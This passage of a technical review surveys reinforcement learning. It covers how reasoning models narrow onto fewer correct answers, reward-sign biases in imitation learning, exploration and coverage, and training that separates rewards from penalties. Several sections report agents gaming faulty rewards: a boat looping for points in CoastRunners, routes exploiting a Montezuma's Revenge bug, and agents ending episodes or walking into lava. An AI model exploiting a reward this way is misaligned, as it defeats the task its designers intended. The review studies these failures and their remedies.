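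### Selection and reinforcement among correct answers

A training run has no list of the correct answers, so it can reward only those that the model happens to produce. In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) prove two results about the consequences, which they call selection bias and reinforcement bias.

Because of selection bias, a correct answer that the model is likely to give has a better chance of earning any reward than a less likely one. An answer with probability p appears at least once in N samples with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. In eight samples from Dymetman's base model, answer 2 has an 86% chance of appearing and answer 1 has 57%. If an answer does not appear, the update treats it as wrong. Suppose the samples include answers 2 and 3 but miss answer 1. At β = 0.455, the best policy given these samples gives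 answer 1 with a probability of 2.4%, down from 10%. If answer 1 had appeared too, its probability would have risen to 18%.

Reinforcement bias concerns how much probability each correct answer gains. If training has found every correct answer, each gains in proportion to its starting probability. In the filtered model, answer 2 has gained 22 percentage points and answer 1 has gained 10. Both probabilities have doubled, so answer 2 is still 2.2 times as likely as answer 1. Gai and colleagues describe the unequal gains as sharpening the distribution further, but these gains alone do not narrow the set of correct answers. In their model, the set narrows because the samples miss some correct answers.

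Without a penalty, repeated updates do change the proportions. GRPO adjusts an answer's score each time it appears in a group, so a common correct answer receives more upward adjustments than a rare one. Lochab and colleagues prove that each update raises, on average, the logarithm of the ratio of the more likely correct answer's probability to the less likely one's, by an amount proportional to the difference between the two probabilities. The table shows the result of applying this average update in very small steps, starting from Dymetman's base model.

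| Model | Share of attempts correct | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Effective number of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 10% | 22% | 18% | 2.9 |
| During training | 90% | 10% | 51% | 29% | 2.5 |
| Later in training | 99% | 4% | 78% | 17% | 1.9 |
| Filtered model | 100% | 20% | 44% | 36% | 2.9 |

The last column uses a measure from *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), which converts the entropy of the correct answers alone into a count, so three equally common correct answers count as 3. The measure distinguishes narrowing from ordinary learning, because moving probability from wrong answers to correct ones doesn't change the count if the proportions among the correct answers stay the same. In this example, answer 1 is correct but becomes rarer than it was before training. If training continued indefinitely, answer 2 would end up with all the probability.

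Lochab and colleagues tested the mechanism in a simulation with three correct answers, where they could observe every probability. The answer that began as the most likely came to dominate. When all three began equally likely, one still came to dominate, because chance gave it a lead that the updates then enlarged. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) gives a graph-colouring example with six valid answers, in which a policy became more accurate while its correct outputs concentrated on one.

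Lochab and colleagues call the loss irreversible once an answer's probability falls far below one divided by the group size. This is true in practice, because an answer that rare seldom appears in a group. However, *Not All Entropy Is Equal* notes that models of this kind generally do not reduce an answer's probability to exactly zero.

As a remedy, Gai and colleagues propose rewarding correct answers more when the model rarely gives them. They add a bonus of −γ ln p to the reward for a correct answer, where p is the answer's probability and γ sets the size of the bonus. If γ is half of β, answers 1, 2 and 3 make up 26%, 39% and 35% of the best policy's correct answers. If γ equals β, each makes up a third. The bonus goes only to correct answers because a general bonus for variety would also encourage wrong ones. In their mathematics tests, a version of this method that also adjusted the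 reward for wrong answers beat standard GRPO by 0.2 to 2.9 points on pass@1 and by 0.5 to 6.7 points on pass@64.

### Why narrowing on one problem is not enough

Having fewer ways to solve a problem does not make a model less likely to solve it. In the table, the model late in training is right on 99% of attempts, so its pass@k is higher than the base model's at every k. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* proves more generally that no problem's success rate would fall if each problem had its own policy and training followed the exact average update.

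The narrowing that Gai and colleagues and Lochab and colleagues describe cannot by itself explain why a trained model sometimes solves fewer problems than its base model when both get many attempts at each problem. Training on one problem must also reduce success on another. This can happen when many problems share the same strategies, because making one strategy more common makes the others rarer on all of those problems. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives equations for GRPO and two related methods in which a strategy with an early advantage keeps gaining at the expense of the others.

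### The no-free-lunch theorem

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* gives each strategy a weight, the probability that the model uses it on any attempt. Each strategy has some chance of solving each problem, and f is the average of those chances over all problems. Training multiplies each strategy's weight by e^(τf), where τ measures how long training has run, and rescales the weights to total 1. Strategies that do well on average therefore become more common, regardless of which problems they solve.

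The theorem assumes *exclusive specialisation*, meaning that each strategy can solve some problems that no other strategy can. The weights always total 1, so raising one lowers at least one other. When a strategy loses weight, the problems that only it can solve become less likely to be solved. This is why no update can raise pass@1 without a loss on at least one problem.

Suppose strategy A always solves eight of ten problems, and strategy B always solves the other two. A model that uses each strategy half the time solves any given problem on half its attempts, so its pass@1 is 0.50. Its pass@10 is 1 − 0.5^10, or about 0.999. The average success rate is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, so each unit of training time multiplies the odds of using A by e^0.6, or about 1.8. After about 7.7 units, the model uses A on 99% of attempts.

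Its pass@1 is then 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01, or 0.79. With ten attempts, it almost always solves A's eight problems, but its chance of solving each of B's two problems is only 1 − 0.99^10, or 0.096. Its pass@10 is therefore 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.096, or 0.82.

| Use of A / B | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 75% / 25% | 0.65 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 90% / 10% | 0.74 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
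| 99% / 1% | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

The original even mix overtakes the 99% mix at three attempts per problem. But most of the gain in accuracy can come with little loss in pass@10. Moving to 75% raises pass@1 by 15 percentage points and lowers pass@10 by about one, while moving from 90% to 99% adds only about five points to pass@1 and lowers pass@10 by 11. The paper suggests making this choice explicit by limiting how far training may reduce the success rate on any problem. In this example, a rule that no success rate may fall by more than half would stop training at 75%. If no success rate could fall at all, the model would stay at 50% and gain no accuracy.

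### How a generalist removes the price

Exclusive specialisation is a strong assumption, and the paper shows that a weaker one is not enough. In its counterexample, each of three strategies is the best at one of three problems:

- Strategy C solves problem 1 every time, problem 2 on 90% of attempts and problem 3 on 50%.
- Strategy D solves problem 2 every time, problem 1 on 90% of attempts and problem 3 on 50%.
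- Strategy G solves problems 1 and 2 on 96% of attempts and problem 3 every time.

A model that uses the three strategies equally solves problems 1 and 2 on about 95% of attempts and problem 3 on 67%. If training makes the model use only G, the success rates rise to 96%, 96% and 100%. C and D were each the best at some problem, but G is close enough to them there that dropping them lowers no success rate. Switching entirely to a strategy that matched or beat the others on every problem would also lower no success rate.

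There is a trade-off exactly when some set of positive weights on the problems makes all the strategies equally valuable. For strategies A and B, counting each of B's problems four times works, because A's eight problems and B's two then carry equal total weight. No such weights exist for C, D and G. C and D are equally valuable only if problems 1 and 2 have the same weight, and G then does better than either of them on those two problems combined and also on problem 3.

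The trained model can also do worse on one problem without the base model winning when both get many attempts. The paper proves that the base model does win when only strategies with below-average success rates can solve the hardest problems, because training makes those strategies rarer. If a more successful strategy can also solve the hardest problems, the losses may fall on easier problems that the trained model still solves within a few attempts. The paper is inconsistent about how reliably this protects the trained model. Its main text reports that the base model overtook it in none of 400 simulated cases of this kind, but its appendix reports 15%.

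### Which assumptions real models may break

The theorem uses one set of strategy weights for every problem. A real language model reads the problem before it answers, so it can learn to use A on some problems and B on others. If it chose the right strategy on 90% of attempts at each problem, its pass@1 would be 0.90, higher than any mix in the table, and its pass@10 would be almost 1, about the same as the even mix. How much coverage a real model loses therefore depends partly on how well it can tell problems apart, which the theorem does not include.

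The strategies are also fixed, so training can change how often the model uses each one but cannot improve them, combine them or create new ones. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning cannot widen the range of problems a model can solve, but this largely follows from its setup. If training raised A's success rate on B's two problems from zero to, say, 30%, a model that used only A would have a 97% chance of solving each of them at least once in ten attempts.

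Treating a strategy's chance of solving a problem as exactly zero is another idealisation, since a poor strategy may still succeed occasionally. The appendix assumes that every strategy has some chance on every problem, which contradicts the definition of exclusive specialisation, but this does not undermine the basic argument because its proof does not use that assumption. The paper also proves a version without zeros, in which each strategy must be far better on some problem than all the others combined.

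The results on single problems also rely on simplifications. They assume that each answer's probability can change independently, but a language model's answers share parameters. Rewarding one solution may also make a similar one more likely, so a correct answer that never appears in the samples may still become more likely. Gai and colleagues also analyse only one round of sampling from the base model, whereas a real training run has many.

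All of these papers are recent preprints. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, like Dymetman's paper, has a single author. Its numerical checks test the mathematical model, and its only evidence from trained language models is a set of curves from another paper, with values at five different numbers of attempts.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) interpret such curves differently in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. A problem that a model solves once in eight attempts already has a pass@64 above 99.9%, so further training on it can hardly raise coverage but still concentrates probability on the solutions the model favours. If most updates go to problems like this, average pass@k at large k can fall even while the model learns to solve some problems it could not solve before. To detect those gains, a researcher would have to compare the model's results before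 and after training, problem by problem.

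## Simulated agents that loop, stop early or leave states unvisited

A language model working on a math problem usually gets one reward, after its answer. An agent in a simulated world often gets a reward at every step, and its actions can determine when the attempt, or *episode*, ends. Its total reward then depends on both how well it acts and how long the episode lasts.

Suppose a designer adds 1 point to the reward for every step. If every episode lasts 100 steps, all policies gain 100 points and their ranking stays the same. But if the agent can finish early, a policy that takes 100 steps gains 90 more points than one that takes ten. When the reward for every step is positive, finishing the task means giving up future reward, which creates *survival bias*. When the reward for every step is negative, the agent can do best by ending the episode quickly, whether or not it has done the task,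 which is called *termination bias* or penalty bias. Both biases arise because the reward after an episode ends is normally zero, which is worse than a positive reward and better than a negative one.

### When looping pays more than finishing

Much of the evidence comes from *imitation learning*, in which an agent learns to copy an expert. In a common method, Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning (GAIL), a second network called the discriminator estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert rather than the agent. The agent's reward rises with D according to a formula that researchers choose. The reward −ln(1 − D) is always positive, and ln D is always negative. Their sum is a "neutral" reward, which can have either sign. At D = 0.5, the three rewards are 0.69, −0.69 and 0.

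Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, analyse an ideal discriminator that pays R for every action the expert would take and 0 for any other. Suppose the delivery robot is learning to copy a human courier and is two steps from the customer's door. Delivering the parcel ends the episode. A reward one step in the future counts for γ times as much as a reward now, where γ is the *discount factor*, so finishing is worth R(1 + γ). The robot could instead take the first step, step back for no reward, and repeat this forever. It would then earn R on every second step, which is worth

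R(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = R/(1 − γ²).

Looping yields a higher return than finishing when 1/(1 − γ²) > 1 + γ. Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ² gives 1 > 1 + γ − γ² − γ³, which simplifies to γ + γ² > 1. This holds when γ exceeds (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. At γ = 0.5, finishing returns 1.5R and looping returns about 1.33R. At γ = 0.99, a standard setting, finishing returns 1.99R and looping returns about 50R.

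Jena and colleagues get the same threshold for an expert path of any length because their looping agent copies the expert until the last step. The earlier rewards cancel, so only the last one affects the threshold.

A discriminator that has learned from data gives a different threshold. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, while the agent goes back to state 1 once before finishing. Moves from 1 to 2 make up half of the expert's moves and half of the agent's, so D is 0.5 and the reward for each is 0.69. The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's moves but a quarter of the agent's, so D is 2/3 and the reward is 1.10. The move back has no reward. At γ = 0.99, the total discounted reward is 2.44 for the detour and 1.78 for the expert's path. With these rewards, the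 detour earns more whenever γ is above about 0.73, so 0.99 is far above the threshold in both examples.

As with the agent that avoids its maze, more exploration would not help here, because the fault lies in the reward.

Termination bias can also outweigh the discriminator's information about the expert. Suppose the goal is ten steps away and each step towards it has D = 0.5. A pool of lava that ends the episode is two steps away, and each step towards it has D = 0.05 because it looks very unlike the expert's behaviour. With the negative reward and γ = 0.99, walking into the lava gives a return of −6.0, which is higher than the −6.6 for reaching the goal.

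### Which reward failed on which tasks

Jena and colleagues tested the rewards in five small grid worlds. In two of them, Empty and DoorKey, only reaching the goal ends the episode. The other three have wrong endings:

- GoToDoor ends when the agent opens any of four doors, but only the red one counts as success.
- RedBlueDoors ends when the agent opens the blue door, even if it has not opened the red one first.
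- DistShift ends if the agent touches lava.

Each agent learned from 1,000 expert episodes of about ten steps each. With the positive reward, agents succeeded in 3% of episodes in Empty and never in the other worlds, and their episodes ran to the time limit. With the negative reward, they always succeeded in Empty and DoorKey, and in 83% to 93% of episodes in the worlds with wrong endings. With the neutral reward, they succeeded in 91% to 97% of episodes in the worlds with wrong endings.

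A control run separated the effect of the reward's sign from that of learning from the expert. The researchers fixed D at 0.5, so the agent received a reward of −0.69 at every step and learned nothing about the expert. It still solved Empty every time. For GoToDoor, the paper's text gives the control a success rate of 25%, which is what an agent would get by opening the nearest of four doors, but the results table gives 38%.

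The evidence against the positive reward is clear, but the evidence that neutral rewards work better than negative ones is weaker. Each figure comes from three training runs with 20 test episodes each, so the difference between 93% and 97% in GoToDoor is about two episodes.

Wang and Li (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, found almost the opposite on six simulated control tasks, mostly walking and running. The table shows their main results, which used five expert episodes per task, alongside those of Jena and colleagues. A normalised control score of about 1 indicates successful imitation.

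| Reward | Grid worlds that end only at the goal (success rate) | Grid worlds with wrong endings (success rate) | Control tasks that end after a fall (score) | Control tasks of fixed length (score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0–3% | 0% | 0.97–1.10 | 0.91–1.10 |
| Negative | 100% | 83–93% | 0.00–0.02 | 0.89–1.10 |
| Neutral | 100% | 91–97% | 0.00–0.32 | 0.91–1.11 |

The sign made little difference when the agent could not change the length of the episode. When a fall ended the episode, the negative reward failed because falling was the quickest way to stop accumulating it. The positive reward worked because survival bias favoured staying upright, which an agent must do to walk. Kostrikov and colleagues had already shown the effect of the sign alone by training Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with the positive reward and D fixed at 0.5. Hopper reached about a third of the expert's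 score and did better than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly.

Wang and Li conclude that survival bias may be less widespread than researchers had thought. However, their tasks mostly reward staying upright and moving, so they were unlikely to reveal the bias. Together, the two studies show that the task determines which reward sign is harmful, but neither shows how common each kind of task is outside these benchmarks.

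When the neutral reward fails, it is probably because the discriminator can easily tell the agent from the expert early in training, so D is low and the reward is mostly negative (−2.2 at D = 0.1). Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents then often learn to end episodes early. The learning algorithm also matters, since on a two-legged walking task Wang and Li's neutral reward scored 0.32 with one standard algorithm, PPO, but worked well with another, TD3.

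### Giving the end of an episode a value

Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy is to treat the end as a state in which the agent stays forever. They have the discriminator learn a reward for that state, as it does for any other, instead of assuming that the end is worth zero. If the robot receives a reward of R per step in the end state, finishing the delivery is worth R/(1 − γ), or 100R at γ = 0.99, compared with 50R for looping.

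The test used a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block or push one block next to another. With 600 human demonstrations and the positive reward, the agent failed completely when the end state was worth zero, but soon imitated the task when the end state's reward was learned.

The remedy works less well when an episode can end in several ways, because the same end state follows all of them. If the robot could end the episode immediately by driving into a river, it would earn nothing for that step and R per step afterwards, or 99R in total, only 1% less than the value of a delivery. In Jena and colleagues' tests, the method succeeded in 26% of episodes in GoToDoor, 70% in RedBlueDoors and 76% in DistShift. Their version of the method, though, used a different learning algorithm from the original.

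A designer can also change what ends an episode. *HERO* (2026) describes an agent that explores an unknown area and must then leave by an exit. If it reaches the exit before covering enough of the area, it receives a penalty and the episode continues, so it cannot avoid later penalties by rushing to the exit. An early arrival is acceptable only if no useful unexplored area remains nearby.

### Looping for points

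OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known example of an agent that loops. The agent was trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which players score by hitting targets along the course. The game does not directly reward progress, but OpenAI had assumed that a high score would reflect finishing the race. The agent instead circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20% higher than human players.

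The agent earned more reward in the lagoon than it would have by finishing the race, so searching the course more thoroughly would not have changed the result. OpenAI suggested learning from human demonstrations as one remedy, since most people would try to finish. The robot-arm experiment shows that demonstrations are not enough if the imitation reward itself favours staying in the episode.

A second game, Montezuma's Revenge, gives some idea of how often a search for points can end in a loop. The player explores rooms full of traps, and a bug can keep them in a treasure room where gems worth 1,000 points keep appearing. In *Go-Explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) ran a search algorithm 100 times, and 57 runs completed the first level. In 51 of these, the highest-scoring route exploited the bug. The researchers had to remove such routes before using the results to train a policy.

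### How to count the states an agent visits

Other agents miss the best outcome because they never visit the part of the environment that contains it. More exploration can help them, so researchers need to measure state coverage separately from reward, just as they measure a language model's answer coverage separately from its accuracy.

The simplest measure is the share of states that the agent has visited at least once. *Behavioral Exploration* (2025) gives one that also depends on the number of visits:

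coverage = 1 / Σ 1/(N + λ),

where N is the number of visits to a state, λ is a constant and the sum runs over all states. Suppose the delivery robot makes 100 visits to four districts and λ is 1. If it visits each district 25 times, its coverage is 6.5. If it visits one district 97 times and the others once each, its coverage is 0.66, even though it has been everywhere. The least-visited districts dominate the sum.

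Video games have too many states to count, so Ecoffet and colleagues group them into cells. One version shrinks each image to 11 × 8 grey pixels and treats matching images as the same cell. Another defines cells by the character's position, room number and details such as which keys it holds. The researchers also count rooms, which are easier to interpret, but note that other studies seldom report this number.

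High coverage is not always desirable. *Behavioral Exploration* points out that covering every reachable state can be impossible or very wasteful. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compares an agent that gets a bonus for unfamiliar states with one that searches for a single goal. The agent with the bonus covered 65% to 91% of a grid, depending on the test. In tests with distracting or irrelevant features, the paper treats lower coverage as a strength, because an agent that ignores those features has less to visit.

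### How early rewards keep an agent from exploring

Pitfall, another video game, has 32 treasures spread over 255 rooms, and many actions incur small penalties. An agent that starts with random moves meets many penalties before it finds any treasure. Ecoffet and colleagues report that ordinary reinforcement learning agents learned to stand still or move back and forth near the start. This is the best policy the agents have found, but it prevents them from finding treasure and learning that a better policy exists.

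In *First return, then explore* (2020), Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues describe a household robot that earns more reward the closer it gets to a coffee machine, which may lead it into a dead end with a wall between it and the machine. They also criticise reward clipping, a standard practice in game training that limits the size of each reward, because it gives small rewards too much weight compared with large ones.

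The usual remedy is a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, which shrinks as they become familiar. In the 2019 paper, Ecoffet and colleagues suggest two reasons why this often fails. The first is *detachment*. An agent may explore half of a western maze, happen to switch to an eastern one, and use up the bonuses there. The path back to the unexplored half of the western maze no longer carries a bonus, and the agent may have forgotten the way.

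The second, *derailment*, happens because agents explore by adding random actions to what they already do. If reaching a distant room takes 300 exact actions and each has a 1% chance of being replaced by a wrong one, the agent gets there in about 5% of attempts.

Their algorithm, Go-Explore, records every cell it finds and how to reach it. It picks a cell, returns there without any random actions, and only then explores. In Montezuma's Revenge, it found an average of 35 rooms when cells were based on shrunken images and 238 when they were based on position and room number. In Pitfall, it found about 22 rooms and no treasure with the image-based cells, and all 255 rooms with the position-based ones. The researchers think the images failed in Pitfall because many different places in the game look almost identical.

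The 2020 paper includes a more controlled comparison. A simulated robot arm was rewarded only for putting an object on a particular shelf. PPO found no reward in a billion frames. An agent with a bonus for rarely visited cells used the same cells as Go-Explore and 50 times as much experience, but discovered only a fraction of the cells and never earned the task reward. Go-Explore quickly found ways to reach all four shelves, and policies trained on these succeeded in 99% of trials. This is good evidence that a bonus alone was not enough, although Go-Explore also had the advantage of restoring saved simulator states.

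That advantage limits how far the results apply to physical robots, which cannot jump back to an earlier moment. The first-level runs in Montezuma's Revenge used up to 1.2 billion frames, about 230 days of continuous play, and failed attempts did no damage. Exact replay can also favour a bad solution. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of an agent that must cross a busy road. If the traffic is identical in every attempt, the agent can find a gap and run across, but with real traffic it should take a bridge. They suggest training a policy to return to earlier cells under varying conditions, and the 2020 paper includes a version that does this.

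A poorly designed exploration bonus can create a new favoured outcome. *Escaping Offline Pessimism* (2026) tested a reward for being near the boundary of what an agent knew, with no reward for reaching a goal. The reward did not shrink with repeated visits, and the agent settled in one small part of the boundary. Adding a reward for moving along the boundary made the agent circle the uncertain region and collect data all the way round.

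When several agents share a bonus, it can be hard to tell which ones are contributing. *Learning Complementary Routes for Scouting Persimmon Orchards during Shoot Growth with CoverShare* (2026) calculates how much coverage the group would lose without each policy, then gives more of the bonus to policies that visit places the others miss, without changing the total.

### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

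However, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found many cases in which a wrong reward did not lead to bad behaviour. In *offline* reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes and cannot try anything new. The researchers replaced the recorded rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. They trained about 16,000 agents, using five algorithms and dozens of datasets.

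On several datasets for Hopper, which has to move forward without falling, agents trained on wrong rewards often did better than the policy that collected the data. In a few cases, they did better than agents trained on the true reward. On 15 robot-arm tasks, two of the algorithms generally matched or beat direct imitation of the recorded actions, even with wrong rewards.

Part of the explanation is *pessimism*, which means that many offline algorithms assign a low value to any action whose consequences are missing from the records. Suppose rewards range from −1 to 1, γ is 0.99, and an algorithm assumes −1 per step for anything outside the data. If the reversed reward for hopping is −0.5 per step, staying within the data forever is worth −50, while leaving it after ten steps is worth about −95. The agent therefore does better by staying, even though every recorded step has a negative reward.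 Li and colleagues call this tendency a "survival instinct".

The way episode endings are recorded in the data also matters here. When training with wrong rewards, the researchers removed the final transitions from the Hopper data and from similar data for a two-legged robot. A fall then led to an unknown future, to which a pessimistic algorithm assigns a low value, instead of a known ending worth zero.

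The other part of the explanation is that staying within the data has to produce good behaviour. Li and colleagues identify two common reasons why it does:

- In *length-biased* data, longer episodes are better ones. Hopper's recordings stop when it falls, so the longest ones show it hopping successfully. In one dataset, the score was almost proportional to the length.
- In expert data, an agent that stays close to the recorded behaviour copies a good policy.

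The people who collected the data for the robot-arm tasks marked successful episodes as complete and cut off failures after 500 steps. The algorithms treated the completed episodes as lasting forever. The data therefore already separated good behaviour from bad, so the rewards were not the agents' only source of information about the task.

Without these properties, wrong rewards did more harm. HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, has episodes that all last 1,000 steps. On most of its datasets, agents trained on wrong rewards did no better than direct imitation. On one dataset that mixed poor and excellent runs of equal length, performance fell as the rewards became less accurate. Agents also did worse with wrong rewards on Hopper data from many different policies, because they could stay within the data in more ways, some of them bad.

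Broad coverage therefore helps an offline agent only if its reward can distinguish good behaviour in the data from bad. Li and colleagues recommend training with deliberately wrong rewards as a control, because a high benchmark score may reflect how people collected the data more than what the agent learned from its reward. They also warn that if the data is biased against what the user wants, offline training may produce the wrong behaviour even with the right reward.

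## Training experiments that reward right answers and penalise wrong ones separately

When a verifier marks a language model's answers, a training update can make the right ones more likely, the wrong ones less likely, or both. Most training methods do both at once, which makes it hard to tell what each contributes. Researchers can separate the two effects by rewarding one copy of the model only for its right answers (positive-only reinforcement) and penalising another copy only for its wrong ones.

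### One signal at a time

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, ran this comparison on two small open models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B. They trained the models on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. Each model wrote eight answers per problem. Right answers received a reward of +1 and wrong ones −1. The positive-only run discarded the wrong answers before each update, and the negative-only run discarded the right ones. Neither run subtracted a baseline from the rewards.

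The table shows the percentage of MATH test problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved at least once in 1, 4, 16 and 256 attempts. The last row shows the results for a remedy described below.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 83.7 | 91.6 | 96.9 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 81.6 | 86.2 | 91.2 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 86.9 | 92.4 | 96.9 |
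| GRPO | 76.3 | 85.6 | 90.6 | 95.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 86.7 | 91.7 | 96.3 |
| Both, right answers weighted 0.1 | 76.6 | 87.1 | 92.4 | 96.7 |

Only rewarding right answers raised pass@1, the share of problems solved in one attempt, by 10.9 points, but the base model was already ahead at four attempts. At 256 attempts, the trained model trailed the base model by 5.7 points, or roughly 285 of the 5,000 test problems. Only penalising wrong answers raised pass@1 by 12.5 points and did not lower the score at 256 attempts.

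The two smaller tests are much weaker evidence. AIME 2025, a harder competition, has only 30 problems. With 256 attempts at each problem, the base model solved 14, the positive-only model 13 and the negative-only model 16. AMC23 seems to have 40 problems, judging by its percentages. The base and negative-only models solved all 40, and the positive-only model solved 37.

Once a model is right more often than wrong, positive-only training has more answers to learn from than negative-only training, so it may also change the model more, which could exaggerate the contrast between the two. The comparison with GRPO and PPO is even less controlled, because those runs included a small penalty for moving away from the base model and the single-signal runs did not.

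Zhu and colleagues also trained and tested Qwen3-4B with its "thinking mode", in which it can write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, switched off. The untrained model already had the ability to score 94.5% on MATH at one attempt with the mode on. With the mode off, negative-only training brought the model to 94.0% and GRPO brought it to 93.9%. Positive-only training, which strengthens the model's usual answers, did not bring out this ability; it brought no improvement and reduced pass@k on MATH and AMC23.

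### How an update to one token moves the others

A language model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose it picks a token that had probability p, and the finished answer is right. Zhu and colleagues show that the update raises the chosen token's score in proportion to p(1 − p) and lowers every other token's score in proportion to p times that other token's probability. If the answer is wrong, the update lowers the chosen token's score and raises the others, in the same proportions.

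Suppose a model can continue a solution with one of four steps. P and Q lead to the right answer, R leads to a wrong one, and S is nonsense. The table shows one update with a step size of 1.

| Next step | Before | After rewarding P | After penalising R |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (right) | 30.0% | 37.7% | 37.6% |
| Q (right) | 10.0% | 9.9% | 11.2% |
| R (wrong) | 55.0% | 47.5% | 45.7% |
| S (nonsense) | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.5% |

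Both updates raise P's probability by about the same amount. Rewarding P slightly lowers the probability of Q, which is equally correct, while penalising R raises the probability of both. P starts out three times as likely as Q, and the ratio grows to 3.8 after the reward and 3.3 after the penalty. A penalty therefore also favours answers that were already likely, but less strongly than a reward does.

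This can go wrong if the likely alternative is another mistake. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, point out that negative updates strengthen high-probability tokens whether or not they are correct. If only Q were right in the example, and R were penalised, most of the probability R lost would go to P. Each penalty also gives a little probability to nonsense, which matters in longer runs.

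Negative-only training stops learning from a problem once the model no longer gets it wrong, but positive-only training without a baseline keeps strengthening the model's answers even when all eight are right, much like the learner whose baseline lay below every reward. In Zhu and colleagues' runs, entropy fell quickly under positive-only training and stayed near the base model's level under negative-only training, with GRPO and PPO in between.

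A more familiar way to keep entropy up is to add an entropy bonus, but this lowers the scores of tokens that are more likely than average and raises the rest, whether or not they are plausible. In the example, an entropy bonus would raise the score of the nonsense step S by 0.096 and that of P by only 0.040, whereas penalising R raises P's score by 0.165 and S's by 0.028.

### Giving right answers a tenth of the weight

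Zhu and colleagues' remedy keeps both the reward for right answers and the penalty for wrong ones, but scales the reward down to 0.1. On MATH, this matched the best pass@1 in the comparison, 76.6%, and kept pass@256 at 96.7%, within 0.2 points of the base model. On AIME 2025, the model trained this way solved 17 of the 30 problems in 256 attempts, three more than the base model. On AMC23, it missed one problem that the base model solved.

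Negative-only training did about as well as the weighted version, which includes a small reward for right answers. But the paper's appendix reports that negative-only training got noticeably worse when it ran for hundreds of updates, while the weighted version did not. Penalties only indicate which answers should become less likely, so over a long run some reward seems necessary to keep right answers likely.

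### When one signal alone does damage

In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) also rewarded right answers and penalised wrong ones separately, using three starting models. They found that the outcome depended heavily on the starting model.

Both papers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Only rewarding right answers or only penalising wrong ones raised its training reward, but less than doing both. Either method alone worsened a version of Qwen that had already learned to reason by imitating answers from DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model.

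The third model, Qwen3-8B-Base, failed in two different ways. Under positive-only training, its answers grew shorter until it gave only a final answer, with no working. The reward fell sharply but later recovered, because the verifier checks only the final answer and rewards a lucky guess as much as a derivation. Accuracy still fell on most of the validation problems. Under negative-only training, the reward fluctuated without lasting progress, and the model eventually produced garbled text. Tang and colleagues attribute this to repeated penalties moving probability from likely tokens to unlikely ones, similar to the small gains of step S in the example.

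They object that Zhu and colleagues drew their conclusion from too few models and one simple dataset. The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, though, and several differences between the experiments could account for it:

- Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen a great deal of mathematical reasoning before this training, so when a penalty moved probability to the model's next most likely step, that step was often a good one. A general base model may have fewer good alternatives.
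- Tang and colleagues used harder problems and trained for 300 steps. They also split each batch into 16 updates, compared with four for Zhu and colleagues, whose own appendix warns that long negative-only runs deteriorate.
- On the shared model, negative-only training equalled DAPO at 32 attempts but did not beat it. DAPO is a variant of GRPO designed partly to stop entropy from collapsing, so it is a harder method to beat than the GRPO and PPO versions in the first paper.

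Neither paper varies these factors one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown.

Tang and colleagues also varied the weights on right and wrong answers in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scaling one by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5 while holding the other fixed. The ratio between the weights mattered more than their absolute sizes. Doubling the weight on right answers had much the same effect as halving the weight on wrong ones. The best validation results came at a positive-to-negative ratio of 0.5, which seems to contradict the earlier figure of 0.1.

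However, the two numbers are on different scales. GRPO and its variants subtract the group's average reward, so the positive and negative scores in each group cancel exactly. Halving the positive scores therefore always gives right answers half the total weight of wrong ones. With raw rewards of +0.1 and −1, the balance depends on how many answers are right. If six of eight are right, they have a total weight of 0.6 against 2 for the wrong ones, a ratio of 0.3. If seven are right, the ratio is 0.7. The two recommendations are therefore close for a model that already gets most problems right.

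In Tang and colleagues' own tests, the earlier paper's weighted reward beat DAPO by about one percentage point of average accuracy on each of the three models. Their refinement, A3PO, gives double weight to the most surprising tokens in right answers and the most confident tokens in wrong ones, then lowers both weights to normal over 200 steps. It beat the weighted reward by a further 2.5 to 3.4 points. These figures measure accuracy at one attempt, so they don't show how A3PO affects answer coverage. For every method, the researchers reported the checkpoint with the best average on the test benchmarks themselves, which somewhat inflates all the scores.

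### Does training only sharpen what the base model can do?

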